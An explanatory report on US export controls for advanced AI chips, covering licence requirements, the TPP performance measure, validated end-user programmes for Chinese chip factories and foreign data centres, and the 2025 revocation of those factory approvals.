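# Validated end-user and consortium arrangements for sharing AI chips with allies under export controls

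## How US export controls on AI chips work, and what advance approval changes

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, which companies link together by the thousand to train and run AI models. The restrictions are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which specify which goods need a government licence, and for which destinations, users and uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these regulations. China is the main target. BIS (2026) has also said it is committed to the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes, which in practice means selling large numbers of chips to allies and less close partners. Licensing each sale separately works against this second aim, because even trusted buyers must wait for an official decision on every order.

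Officials and companies have tried two ways around the difficulty. One is for the US government to vet a foreign buyer in advance as a *validated end user* (VEU), so that suppliers may ship listed goods to it without a licence for each sale. The other is to supply chips through a consortium, a group of companies or of governments that accepts common conditions.

BIS has rewritten the chip controls several times since it introduced them in October 2022, and one of the changes still trips up readers of the regulations. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, the agency issued the AI Diffusion Rule, with a licence requirement for advanced chips worldwide and a sorting of countries into tiers. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but took the text off the books only on 19 November 2026, through BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*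 (2026). For eighteen months, then, the printed regulations and the requirements in force were different things, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a lack of clarity over which parts still counted. Older copies of the EAR are unsafe guides to current law for this reason. (The vocabulary has shifted too: under Executive Order 14434, BIS now writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write "artificial intelligence".)

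### How a chip comes under the EAR

US-origin items fall under the EAR wherever they are in the world. That test alone would miss most AI chips, because Nvidia designs its processors in California but has the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make them. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends the EAR to foreign-made items that are the direct product of specified US technology or software, or that come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Leading chip factories depend on American tools, so the rule can cover many chips made abroad. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned in May 2025 that even using Ascend chips, which the Chinese company Huawei designs, "risks violating" the regulations.

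The Diffusion Rule widened this reach to cover advanced chips in every country, whatever their destination. The rescission was incomplete on this point because, as Morrison Foerster points out, the November 2026 rule kept the worldwide scope.

Most items under the EAR can be sent to most places without a licence, but the rules continue to apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. An *export* takes the item out of the United States, a *reexport* takes it from one foreign country to another, and a *transfer (in-country)* passes it to a new user or a new use inside one foreign country. A German company that can buy Nvidia processors without a licence still needs one to send them on to China. For a long time, renting out the processors' computing power over a network did not count as any of the three, because no hardware or code changed hands. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues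 Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces that position to a BIS advisory opinion of January 2009, which the November rule narrows.

### The control entries and the measure of computing power

BIS lists controlled goods under five-character codes called Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs). In 3A090, for example, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Each entry gives a heading, the licence requirements, the licence exceptions that may be available and the items it covers, according to BIS's guide to ECCNs.

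Two entries matter for AI. Entry 3A090 covers the most powerful processors in paragraph a, a weaker class in paragraph b and high-bandwidth memory in paragraph c. Entry 4A090 covers computers and servers that contain such processors. Some products are listed elsewhere because of another feature, such as encryption, and have ".z" after their code to show that they contain an advanced chip. An exporter therefore cannot avoid the control by selling a finished server instead of a processor on its own.

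The yardstick for all this is *total processing performance* (TPP). A technical note to 3A090 defines it, and in simplified form the definition is:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying speed by bit length offsets this, allowing a fair comparison between a chip with a high speed at 8 bits and one with a moderate speed at 16 bits. If a chip gives different results at different bit lengths, the highest result counts.

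Nvidia's H100, in its main server version, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800 (990 times 16). The TPP is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the speed doubles to about 1,980 trillion while the bit length halves. Sales brochures often list twice these speeds, based on the chip skipping half of its calculations because the numbers are zero, but the EAR measure ignores that shortcut. When BIS revised the entry in October 2023, it set the main threshold for paragraph a at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's, with a second test for smaller chips that have a lot of computing power for their size.

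WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains *aggregate TPP* as the sum of the TPP of all the advanced chips and listed equipment in a group. This allows BIS to set a limit for a whole data centre. The November rule uses a limit of 12 million. TechCrunch, cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), put that at about 750 H100s, close to the 760 from the arithmetic above.

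### Destination, user and use

After establishing that a chip falls under 3A090 or 4A090, an exporter has to check three things, any of which can create a licence requirement.

Whether a chip export needs a license depends first on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups by trust and risk, and one country can belong to several. Group A:5 holds close partners. Groups D:1 and D:4 hold countries that raise national security and missile technology concerns, respectively, and D:5 holds countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The basic license requirement for advanced chips covers D:1, D:4 and D:5. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, the requirement as of July 2026 excluded any country also in A:5 or in A:6, another group of partners.

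The end user can trigger the licence requirement even where the destination does not. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply any buyer, wherever located, that has its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. Supplying a Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt therefore requires a licence, even though Germany as a destination does not trigger the requirement. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different section of the EAR, and exporters asked whether it had lapsed along with the rest of that rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it had not.

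Finally, the need for a licence depends on the end use. Part 744 of the EAR lists activities for which nobody may supply controlled items without a licence, including work on weapons of mass destruction and certain supercomputers. Since 19 November 2026, the list has also included operating data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. These controls depend on what the exporter knows, and under the EAR an exporter counts as knowing if the circumstances should have made it suspicious.

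### What the controls still aim to prevent

In the preamble to the November rule, BIS says the purpose is to keep adversaries from getting computing power they could use to train and run models for military and intelligence work, including weapons development and cyber-espionage. That goal is narrower than keeping every advanced chip out of China, and since January 2026 US policy has been openly narrower too.

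Until 15 January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to ship advanced AI chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it refused them unless the applicant could show an unusual reason for approval. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then introduced case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X is also below them, but by much less. Chips at or above either limit are still subject to the presumption of denial.

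Among other conditions, the applicant must certify that the sales will not delay American customers' orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American users, and that its total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that higher US tariffs on semiconductors at the same performance thresholds were introduced alongside the policy.

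The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same H200s for a data centre in a third country still faces the presumption of denial, so, oddly, its chances of approval are formally better at home than abroad. One plausible explanation is that BIS would rather let a limited number of older chips into China through a channel where it can count them than have Chinese firms acquire them elsewhere. The rule's own stated aims are to preserve American leadership in AI and protect American supply.

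### Which allies and partners need a licence

The position in December 2026 follows from the July rule on the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the November rule, which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) summarises as a set of targeted controls in place of the worldwide requirement. For an H100-class purchase it comes to this:

| Destination or buyer | Licence requirement |
|---|---|
| Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Australia and other close allies | None for an ordinary purchase |
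| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Licence, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier reports to BIS |
| United Arab Emirates | Licence, unless the recipient is on a list of approved entities |
| Other countries subject to the D:1 and D:4 requirement, including most of the Middle East | Licence |
| China, the rest of D:5, and Macau | Licence, with a presumption of denial outside the January 2026 policy |
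| Any buyer with headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau | Licence, wherever the buyer is |

"Ordinary" in the first row means that neither the user nor the use triggers a separate requirement. For example, a purchase by a British data centre that rents most of its capacity to a Chinese developer is not ordinary.

Advance approval currently does little for close allies. A German cloud company, for example, does not need a licence with or without VEU status. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences nearly everywhere, which explains some of the interest allied buyers showed in approved status in 2025. With that worldwide requirement gone, approval matters to the partners in the middle of the table: Gulf states with money for very large data centres, and South-East Asian countries that do a lot of business with both the United States and China. Even joining the group of close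 partners, A:5, does not always remove the licence requirement. BIS moved the UAE into that group in July 2026 but kept the requirement for advanced chips for everyone there who is not on the approved list.

### One shipment by three routes

Suppose a Saudi cloud company with no Chinese owner and no Chinese customers orders servers with 1,000 H100s, or about 15.8 million TPP, from an American manufacturer. Saudi Arabia has long been in Country Group D:4, so the sale would need a licence because of the destination alone.

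Under the ordinary process, the manufacturer classifies the servers under 4A090, checks the buyer and the intended use, and applies to BIS for permission to make this sale. The application names the parties, the goods, the quantity and the purpose. BIS and other interested departments then review it and approve it, refuse it or attach conditions. BIS estimates that the form takes 29.7 minutes to complete, but gathering the evidence takes longer, as the China conditions show, and the manufacturer must then wait for a decision. Once BIS grants the licence, the manufacturer may ship what it covers. If the Saudi company wants another 1,000 chips the next year, beyond the quantity in the licence, someone must apply again.

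A *licence exception* is a standing permission in the regulations for sales that meet stated terms. The exporter decides whether its sale qualifies and bears the consequences if it is wrong. Some exceptions require it to notify BIS first, but under many of them no official sees the transaction before the goods leave. BIS created an exception for advanced chips, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), in October 2023 and split a second, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), off from it in April 2024. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2024) generally required exporters using either one to have a written purchase order and to respect the general bars on exceptions, including those for sanctioned countries. Neither exception would have covered the Saudi order, because both excluded processors in the top class that their makers design or market for data centres, such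 as the H100. Both could cover a powerful gaming card, which is not designed or marketed for that use.

The third route begins before the Saudi company places an order. BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* sets out the procedure as it stood after October 2024, when BIS opened it to foreign data centres outside the D:5 countries. The company, or a supplier on its behalf, could apply with a list of the goods by ECCN. An interagency panel, the End-User Review Committee, then looked at the company as a whole: its record of using controlled goods properly, its capacity to guard against misuse and diversion of its computing resources, its plans for the technology, its relationships with American and foreign firms, and its agreement to on-site reviews by US officials. The committee also considered how good the home government's export controls were. If the company passed, BIS added it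 to a list in the regulations.

After that, the supplier had little to do beyond obtaining the buyer's written certification about end use and compliance before the first shipment, and telling the buyer in writing which goods were being shipped under the authorisation. No official reviewed individual orders. The buyer had to report to BIS twice a year on its stock of chips, how it was using them and who its customers were. It also had to open its records for inspection on request and report any material change in what it had told the government. BIS could suspend or revoke the status at any time. A company that failed the vetting could still seek ordinary licences.

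Advance approval moves the vetting from the sale to the buyer. With a licence, officials review one transaction before the goods leave and can refuse the next. With a validated end user, they examine the company more closely, then rely on its reports and their own inspections to learn whether their judgement still holds. A buyer with many orders gets them faster and can plan ahead. The government risks a vetting mistake affecting every later shipment until someone notices it.

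BIS abolished the data-centre version of VEU status in November 2026, so this third route is closed to the Saudi company. Holland & Knight do not list the older, general version, for buyers in China and India, among the removals. The UAE's approved-entity list comes closest to a successor for AI chips, and commercial buyers there apply through the same procedure, a request to BIS for an advisory opinion. The exemption for American-owned recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also removes the need for a licence for each sale, but no committee examines the recipient. The recipient qualifies by having an American headquarters, provided the supplier files monthly reports, which WilmerHale describe as containing detailed product information.

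### Company consortia and government consortia

"Consortium" has two meanings in this field, and they have little in common legally. A company consortium is a group of firms that offers a foreign buyer a single package of chips, the servers and data centre around them, AI models, software and services. Its members make commitments to one another, to the customer, and perhaps to a government that sponsors the offer, but they cannot exempt themselves from the EAR. If the package includes H100s for a country in D:4, someone still needs a licence or another authorisation for the chips.

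A government consortium is a group of states that agrees common conditions for exporting, owning or using AI chips. Each member can change the licence requirements in its own law and enforce them on its own territory with its own customs officers and inspectors. Agreement may be slow because each member has chip makers, cloud companies or foreign customers to consider. A company consortium can be ready as soon as its members sign a contract, so a government in a hurry to sell may prefer it, even though BIS must still settle the licensing question.

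## The original validated end-user programme and allied chip factories in China

BIS created the validated end-user programme in June 2007, fifteen years before the first AI chip controls, so that exporters could sell sensitive goods to approved civilian factories in China without a licence for each sale. Many of those goods were machines and materials for making chips. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix and Taiwan's TSMC later relied on the programme to equip their factories in China. Their approvals covered chipmaking tools, not processors for AI data centres. They are relevant to sharing AI chips because the United States withdrew them in 2025 from companies of two close partners, without accusing the companies of any breach.

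### How a firm became a validated end user

BIS's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) introduced the programme together with a new restriction. Exporters would need a licence to send China goods under 31 control entries, which could otherwise go without one, if they knew that the buyer intended a military use. The programme, by contrast, let a factory in China with a clean civilian record obtain controlled goods more easily than its competitors, and BIS thought American exporters might save as much as several million dollars a year in licence applications. China was the only eligible country at first, and approved firms there could use the goods only for civil purposes. BIS later added India, where approved firms could also use them for military purposes.

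An application had to describe the firm's owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any dealings with government or military bodies. It had to give the technical specifications and intended use of each item requested, and the address of every site where the firm would use the goods. It also had to explain how the firm's records would show compliance. Someone with authority to bind the firm had to sign a statement agreeing to on-site reviews by US officials. Approval covered only the items on the firm's list. Some exporters had wanted approved firms to receive anything on the control list, but BIS refused, giving the example of a chemical factory that asks for chipmaking tools.

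Commerce officials examined each application first. *Export Controls* (2008), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes their four checks. The officials confirmed the firm's ownership and licensing history, searched for adverse enforcement information, checked whether the items suited the firm's business, and had the intelligence agencies vet the parties.

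The application then went to the End-User Review Committee, which was made up of the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce and chaired by Commerce. The committee had 30 days to decide after a complete application was circulated, not counting time spent waiting for further information. Approving a firm, or adding an item to a firm's list, required a unanimous vote, but removing either required only a majority. A single department could therefore block an approval, at least until the dispute went to a higher level.

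Approval had no expiry date, whereas an ordinary licence generally lasted two years. Commerce set out the conditions of approval in an unpublished advisory opinion to each firm, which might require the firm to screen its customers or limit the kinds of chip it made with the equipment. Exporters reported once a year on what they had shipped to each approved firm, with quantities and values. Commerce planned to review each firm every six months using these reports, customs records and intelligence assessments. If something looked wrong, the committee could order an on-site review.

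### The first five firms and the problem of inspection

Commerce approved five firms in October 2007. Applied Materials China, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) and Shanghai Hua Hong NEC could receive chipmaking equipment or materials, while National Semiconductor and BHA Aerocomposite Parts could receive other goods. The five had accounted for 18 per cent of the value of licensed American trade with China in 2006, and Commerce expected a second group of five to raise the share to 40 per cent. A programme with ten members could have removed a good part of the licensing workload.

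The choice of firms drew criticism at once. Export Law Blog relayed an Associated Press report that two of them had links to the Chinese military. Hua Hong NEC belonged to a state company that supplied electronics to the armed forces, and a maker of Chinese military aircraft owned part of BHA, as did the American companies Boeing and Hexcel. Edward Markey, a member of the House of Representatives, wrote to Commerce to ask whether the programme had unwisely loosened controls. The committee presumably knew about these owners, since applicants had to disclose them, and judged the risk acceptable. According to GAO, no official visited any of the five firms before approval, because the committee already knew them from their licensing history. That history proved a limited guide in at least one case. In December 2020 the US government put SMIC on the Entity List, its list of foreign firms that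 need a licence for goods others can buy freely, because of the risk of military use.

Inspecting firms after approval was harder still. In 2006, some commenters on the proposed rule warned BIS that China's Ministry of Commerce would not let American officials check approved firms. BIS replied in the final rule that it would explain the programme to Beijing and encourage cooperation, but that the US government alone would decide on American export authorisations. In October 2007, the month the US Commerce Department approved the five firms, the Chinese ministry announced that no entity in China could host foreign officials for export-control investigations without its permission. It also asked the department to approve no more firms until the two sides had agreed on terms for the visits.

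A 2004 understanding between the United States and China already allowed checks on goods shipped under ordinary licences. These checks depended on End-User Statements, which the Chinese ministry issued for such shipments. Shipments to validated end users needed no licence and therefore no statement. BIS had pointed this out to exporters as an advantage, but it also left BIS without the document its inspection arrangements depended on. In April 2008 Commerce asked the five firms to obtain the statements voluntarily, and some suppliers went back to licences to avoid the trouble.

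GAO's auditors found the programme little used and its inspections unready:

- By June 2008 only one of the three firms approved for chipmaking equipment or materials had received any under the programme, which carried about 6 per cent of American exports of such equipment to China.
- Commerce had asked China for one on-site review, and the two sides had postponed it while they negotiated.
- Rules for choosing which firms to visit were still in draft in September 2008, and Commerce's own export control officer in Beijing knew of no procedure for carrying out a visit.

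GAO recommended suspending the programme until Commerce had an agreement with China and written procedures. Commerce disagreed, arguing that the 2004 understanding already covered every export-control inspection in China, that the Chinese government took the same view, and that a new agreement, by then close to completion, would only make reviews less cumbersome. Commerce may have been right that the 2004 understanding applied, since the Chinese ministry had told GAO it would accept visits on those terms. But the terms required statements that the firms had no duty to obtain, and the officer's account made clear that there was no procedure.

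Ordinary licences did not provide much firmer oversight than the programme. From 2002 to 2007, Commerce required a check after delivery as a condition of 62 per cent of its licences for chipmaking equipment and materials going to China. GAO called these checks limited, but Commerce barred it from publishing how many took place.

### Why allied factories held approval after October 2022

The programme continued despite the criticism, and by 2012 the list included two Chinese subsidiaries of Hynix (now SK Hynix), according to a BIS notice quoted in Visual Compliance's *Amendment to Existing Validated End-User Authorizations*. The approval was a convenience at that stage, because without it the company's suppliers could still apply for licences under a policy that favoured civilian buyers.

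The validated end-user programme became much more valuable in October 2022, when BIS restricted exports to China of both AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that a country that can make its own advanced chips has another way to obtain the computing power that the chip controls deny it. The tool restrictions applied to factories in China that made logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or more advanced, flash memory with 128 layers or more, or working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or finer.

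Several factories that met this description belonged to companies from allied or friendly economies. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi, and TSMC makes 16-nanometre logic chips in Nanjing. SK Hynix had also agreed to buy Intel's flash memory plant in Dalian. Chip factories need a continual supply of parts and materials, and memory makers must also replace equipment every few years to keep their costs competitive. Without some form of permission, the controls would have gradually degraded these plants, harming Korean and Taiwanese shareholders as well as customers around the world.

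The United States first gave the companies temporary permission to bring in American equipment, a year at a time. In 2023 it moved Samsung and SK Hynix to the validated end-user programme, and South Korea's presidential office announced that the two could bring in the equipment indefinitely. TSMC announced in 2024 that its Nanjing factory had received the same status.

Adding the new tools to the old approvals would not have been enough, because firms in China could not use goods received under the programme for any activity restricted by part 744 of the EAR. Since October 2022 those activities had included the production of advanced chips, so an approved factory might have received a machine without a licence but been barred from making its normal products with it. BIS therefore exempted firms that it marked in the list of validated end users from the restrictions on advanced chip production,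 and from the parallel limits on Americans who support it. The approval had begun as a way to save paperwork on sales that officials would probably have allowed anyway, but it now permitted these factories to do what the controls were designed to prevent others in China from doing.

### The withdrawal in 2025

On 29 August 2025 BIS announced the end of the arrangement. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), published in the Federal Register on 2 September, removed Samsung China Semiconductor, SK hynix Semiconductor (China) and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian) from the list with effect from 31 December. Despite its name, the Dalian company belonged to Korea's SK Hynix, which had completed its purchase of the plant earlier that year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.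 TSMC does not appear in the rule, but the company said in early September that the US government had separately told it that its Nanjing plant would also lose its status on 31 December.

In the rule, BIS gave no reason for removing the firms beyond the committee's decision to do so. It explained its reasons in a press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), which called the programme a "Biden-era loophole". BIS mainly argued that the programme was unfair because it let a few foreign companies import tools for their chip factories in China without a licence, while no American-owned factory there could. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said the administration wanted to close such loopholes, particularly those that put US companies at a competitive disadvantage.

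The description fits the 2023 expansion but not the programme as a whole, which dated from the Bush administration and had included Hynix for more than a decade. The argument about competition is also weaker than it looks. Intel had sold its Dalian plant, and Micron, the American memory maker that competes most directly with Samsung and SK Hynix, produces its memory wafers outside China. Micron may well gain if its rivals' Chinese plants fall behind, but it had no comparable plant there that needed the same treatment. American toolmakers stood to lose some of their sales to the Korean-owned plants.

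A stronger case for withdrawal rests on security, although BIS did not make it in the release. Advanced factories in China train Chinese engineers and give local suppliers customers with high standards, and Beijing could put pressure on the owners or seize the plants in a crisis. Unlimited access to new tools would make the factories more valuable to China each year. The policy BIS announced fits this concern well. It said it intended to grant the companies licences to operate their existing factories, but not to expand capacity or upgrade technology.

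BIS estimated that the removals would lead to 1,000 additional licence applications a year and 495 hours of extra work, counting only the time needed to complete the forms. Between 2002 and 2007, according to GAO's data, Commerce approved 1,466 licences for chipmaking equipment and materials for the whole of China, or about 244 a year. BIS expected about four times that number of applications from three factories alone, which gives some idea of how many applications the validated end-user approvals had made unnecessary.

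The announcement came four days after South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, met President Trump in Washington. South Korea's public objections were restrained. The industry ministry said it had stressed to the Commerce Department that the stable operation of Korean factories in China mattered to the global chip supply, and that it would keep talking to Washington to limit the effect on the companies. SK Hynix said it would stay in close contact with both governments, and TSMC said it remained committed to keeping Nanjing running. None of them challenged the right of the United States to withdraw the approval, and they had no obvious ground for doing so. The regulations had allowed BIS since 2007 to revise, suspend or revoke the status, in whole or in part.

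### Leverage over a factory already built

A company can decide not to build a factory if it dislikes the terms of an approval. Once it has spent billions of dollars on a plant that depends on American tools, it has little choice but to accept new terms, so the power to revoke gives the United States more leverage after the investment than before it. BIS gave 120 days' notice, which is short compared with the life of a chip factory. It did not have to show misconduct or invite public comment, and the committee needed only a majority vote to revoke.

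BIS could credibly threaten to stop the Korean factories from advancing, but a threat to close them would have been much harder to believe. A sudden halt would also have disrupted the supply of memory to American computer and phone makers and damaged relations with the South Korean government, whose help Washington wanted on other matters. That probably explains why BIS promised licences for existing operations in the same announcement that ended the approvals.

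Even so, the companies had reason to doubt their position throughout the notice period. BIS had stated only what it intended to do, and delays in processing up to 1,000 licence applications a year could have interrupted production even if no one intended it. The line between maintaining a factory and upgrading it is also unclear. A replacement for a worn-out machine is often a newer and better model, and a company might raise output by improving a production step without adding floor space. Under the old approval the companies could order such a machine without asking permission, but now an official would have to decide whether it counted as maintenance or an upgrade.

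The United States then moved to annual licences. Reuters reported on 30 December 2025, the day before the approvals lapsed, that the United States had allowed Samsung and SK Hynix to bring chipmaking tools into their Chinese factories during 2026. TSMC announced an annual licence for Nanjing at the start of January, and said that its suppliers could ship controlled items there without each needing its own licence. One decision could therefore cover a year of deliveries from many suppliers, so the large number of applications that BIS had estimated was largely avoidable.

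An annual licence may differ little from the old status for day-to-day operations, but it differs a good deal for investment. The validated end-user approval stayed in force until the government ended it. An annual licence expires unless the government renews it, so a delay in Washington can now leave the company without one. Equipment for a new production line can take more than a year to order and install, and several more years to pay for itself. A company planning such a line in China has to commit the money before it knows whether it will be able to get the parts to keep the line running.

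## The 2024 programme for approving foreign data centres

In October 2024, BIS opened the validated end-user programme to data centres outside China, its first use of advance approval to share AI chips. The change addressed a difficulty BIS had created a year earlier, when it began to require licences for chips going to the Gulf and Central Asia. At the time, Samsung and SK Hynix still held approvals under the programme for their Chinese factories.

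### The licence requirement of October 2023

The first chip controls, issued in October 2022, mainly targeted China and Macau. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) reported that over the following year BIS saw Chinese companies using third countries to divert restricted goods or gain access to them. In October 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, a total of 43 countries according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The rule took effect on 17 November, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) reported. It covered Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Oman, Bahrain, Egypt and Vietnam. Group D:1 also includes the five former Soviet republics of Central Asia, among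 them Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan.

BIS was worried about Chinese front companies, but it set the licence requirement by country, using groups it had compiled for other purposes. The requirement therefore applied to every buyer in those countries, including state-backed cloud companies with no Chinese connection. Such a company typically adds chips in stages over several years, and it must commit money to land, buildings and electricity well before the last chips arrive. Under ordinary licensing, it could not be sure that BIS would approve the later orders. The licence exceptions were for chips not used in data centres (Mondaq, *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V*, 2024), so they did not help.

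By April 2024, Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, had said that BIS wanted to expand the validated end-user programme (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers*). The rule, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, followed on 2 October (Federal Register, 2024). In it, BIS accepted that operators could run advanced chips in "highly trusted environments" even in countries where it required a licence.

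The rule took effect immediately, with no period for public comment. It applied to any country for which advanced chips needed a licence, except those in D:5. This wording made Macau eligible, probably by oversight, since BIS usually names Macau alongside D:5. BIS excluded Macau when it rewrote the programme in January 2025. An approval could cover any controlled item that needed a licence and was necessary for a data centre, including servers, software and network equipment as well as processors. It could not cover military items or goods that BIS controls for missile technology or crime control reasons.

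### What an applicant had to submit

If the Saudi cloud company in the earlier example, which wanted 1,000 H100s, had applied that October, its government would have had to act too. BIS wrote in the preamble that an interested company's "national government will need to engage the Commerce and State Departments" and give assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. It is unclear how firm this requirement was. BIS's press release, *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), said only that the programme "may include" assurances from the host government, and these assurances were not among the factors that the amended regulation listed for the committee to weigh. That list was open-ended, though, and a company whose government refused to take part would presumably have had little chance.

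The company would have sent BIS everything a factory had to send under the older programme, including details of its ownership, and answered a second set of questions about the data centre.

The company had to list its current and potential customers, unless a law forbade this or the circumstances were exceptional. It also had to explain why it needed each controlled item, and to state in a "technology control plan" how much computing power each type of use would require. Officials could compare these answers and question, for example, a company that asked for 1,000 processors but had prospective customers for only 200. For a data centre that did not yet exist, however, the list of potential customers could be little more than a sales forecast.

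No single question covered a company's business with China. The company had to disclose its dealings with government and military organisations of any country, and with any firm on the Entity List or the Military End-User List. BIS also mentioned the Treasury and State Departments' sanctions lists in the preamble, but left them out of the regulation. Other questions would have revealed Chinese owners, customers and suppliers, but they might not have revealed a research partnership with an unlisted Chinese company unless BIS used its power to ask for more information.

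The company had to describe each site's protections, such as round-the-clock monitoring, and its rules on which employees could enter the building or log in to the machines. It had to submit plans for cybersecurity, logging activity, vetting staff, and investigating and reporting incidents. A cloud provider also had to explain its standard system configuration and how it managed tenants' identities and access. BIS also wanted a description of the network's design and of the firms that provided services to it.

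The preamble and the regulation set different supply-chain requirements. The preamble called for a plan to keep out "prohibited" technology and vendors, which suggests a limited set of banned firms. The regulation required the plan to keep all equipment of Chinese origin out of the data centre and all Chinese vendors out of the supply chain. Many Western and Taiwanese brands make power supplies, cables and cooling equipment in China, so an operator that took the regulation literally would have had to trace the origin of many ordinary parts, which could have been expensive.

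**Export compliance.** The company had to outline its compliance procedures and how it trained its staff in export controls.

BIS expected the rule to produce only ten applications, which suggests that it had a few very large operators in mind.

### The conditions after approval

If the interagency committee agreed, BIS would send the company a letter listing the permitted goods and any conditions. BIS planned to tailor the conditions to the risks of each case, and the rule gave only examples. An operator might have to refuse access to anyone who worked for a company on the Entity List or for a country "of concern". It might also have to keep the computing power it supplied to such countries and companies below "prohibited thresholds", for which BIS published no figures.

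The rule set no limit on the number of chips for a data centre or a country. BIS could have written a quantity into an individual letter, starting from the company's own estimate of its needs. Country-wide limits came only with the January 2025 revision.

The programme controlled location much more tightly. BIS would publish each approved operator's name and site locations, and the operator could use the chips only at those sites. It could move them between its own approved sites in the same country, but it could not pass them to another operator, even an approved one, and it needed separate permission to send them abroad. Each approval covered only one country, so a company with data centres in Saudi Arabia and the UAE would have needed two authorisations and both governments' cooperation.

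These terms were stricter than those for factories. Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024) explains that a firm in the older programme could use its goods at its own facility or at one over which it had effective control, but a data-centre operator could use them only at its "own facility". This restriction suits the industry poorly, because the owner of the chips often rents space in somebody else's building. The January 2025 version addressed such arrangements more directly. The Census Bureau's notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), describes the applicant as the owner of the computing capacity. If the applicant could not vouch for everything itself, it had to identify the other companies involved in running the data centre.

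The operator's half-yearly reports were due on 15 July and 15 January. They had to show its stock of chips, when each delivery had arrived, who had received it, and how each current customer was using its share of the computing power. If BIS dropped the licence requirement for a chip, the special conditions on that chip would also lapse, but the old records would stay open to inspection.

### Why the factory rules were not enough

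The 2007 conditions suited a buyer that used the goods itself. Samsung uses an etching machine in its Xi'an plant to make its own memory chips, so an inspector who finds the machine there, doing the work Samsung described, has learned most of what matters. An inspector who finds a processor in its rack in a Riyadh data centre has learned much less, because the chip may have served dozens of remote customers since the last visit, and one of them may have been training a model for the Chinese military.

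The main condition placed on factories, a ban on transferring the goods, did not restrict the rental of computing power, because BIS did not treat such rental as an export at the time. Under the 2024 programme, BIS could instead influence which customers an operator served. It could refuse to approve an operator whose customers it distrusted, require an operator to exclude certain customers as a condition of approval, and withdraw approval if the operator broke its commitments. This gave BIS some influence over rentals that the general regulations largely did not restrict, but only where an operator wanted approval enough to accept the terms.

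The host government's role was also new. Asking for its assurances before approval was a sensible way to avoid a repeat of the stalled inspections in China, although BIS did not cite those inspections in the 2024 rule.

The reporting rules were still poorly suited to short-term customers. Operators had to list "current" customers in their half-yearly reports, so on a literal reading a company that rented 1,000 H100s from January to April could be missing from the July report. Operators also had to report material changes to the customer list in their applications, but BIS did not say whether one new customer counted as material. BIS could inspect an operator's logs to find out who had used the chips, but this would work best if officials already had a reason to look. It would also depend on the operator having correctly identified its customers, and the published rule left the method for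 doing so largely to the operator's own plan.

### Whether any data centre was admitted

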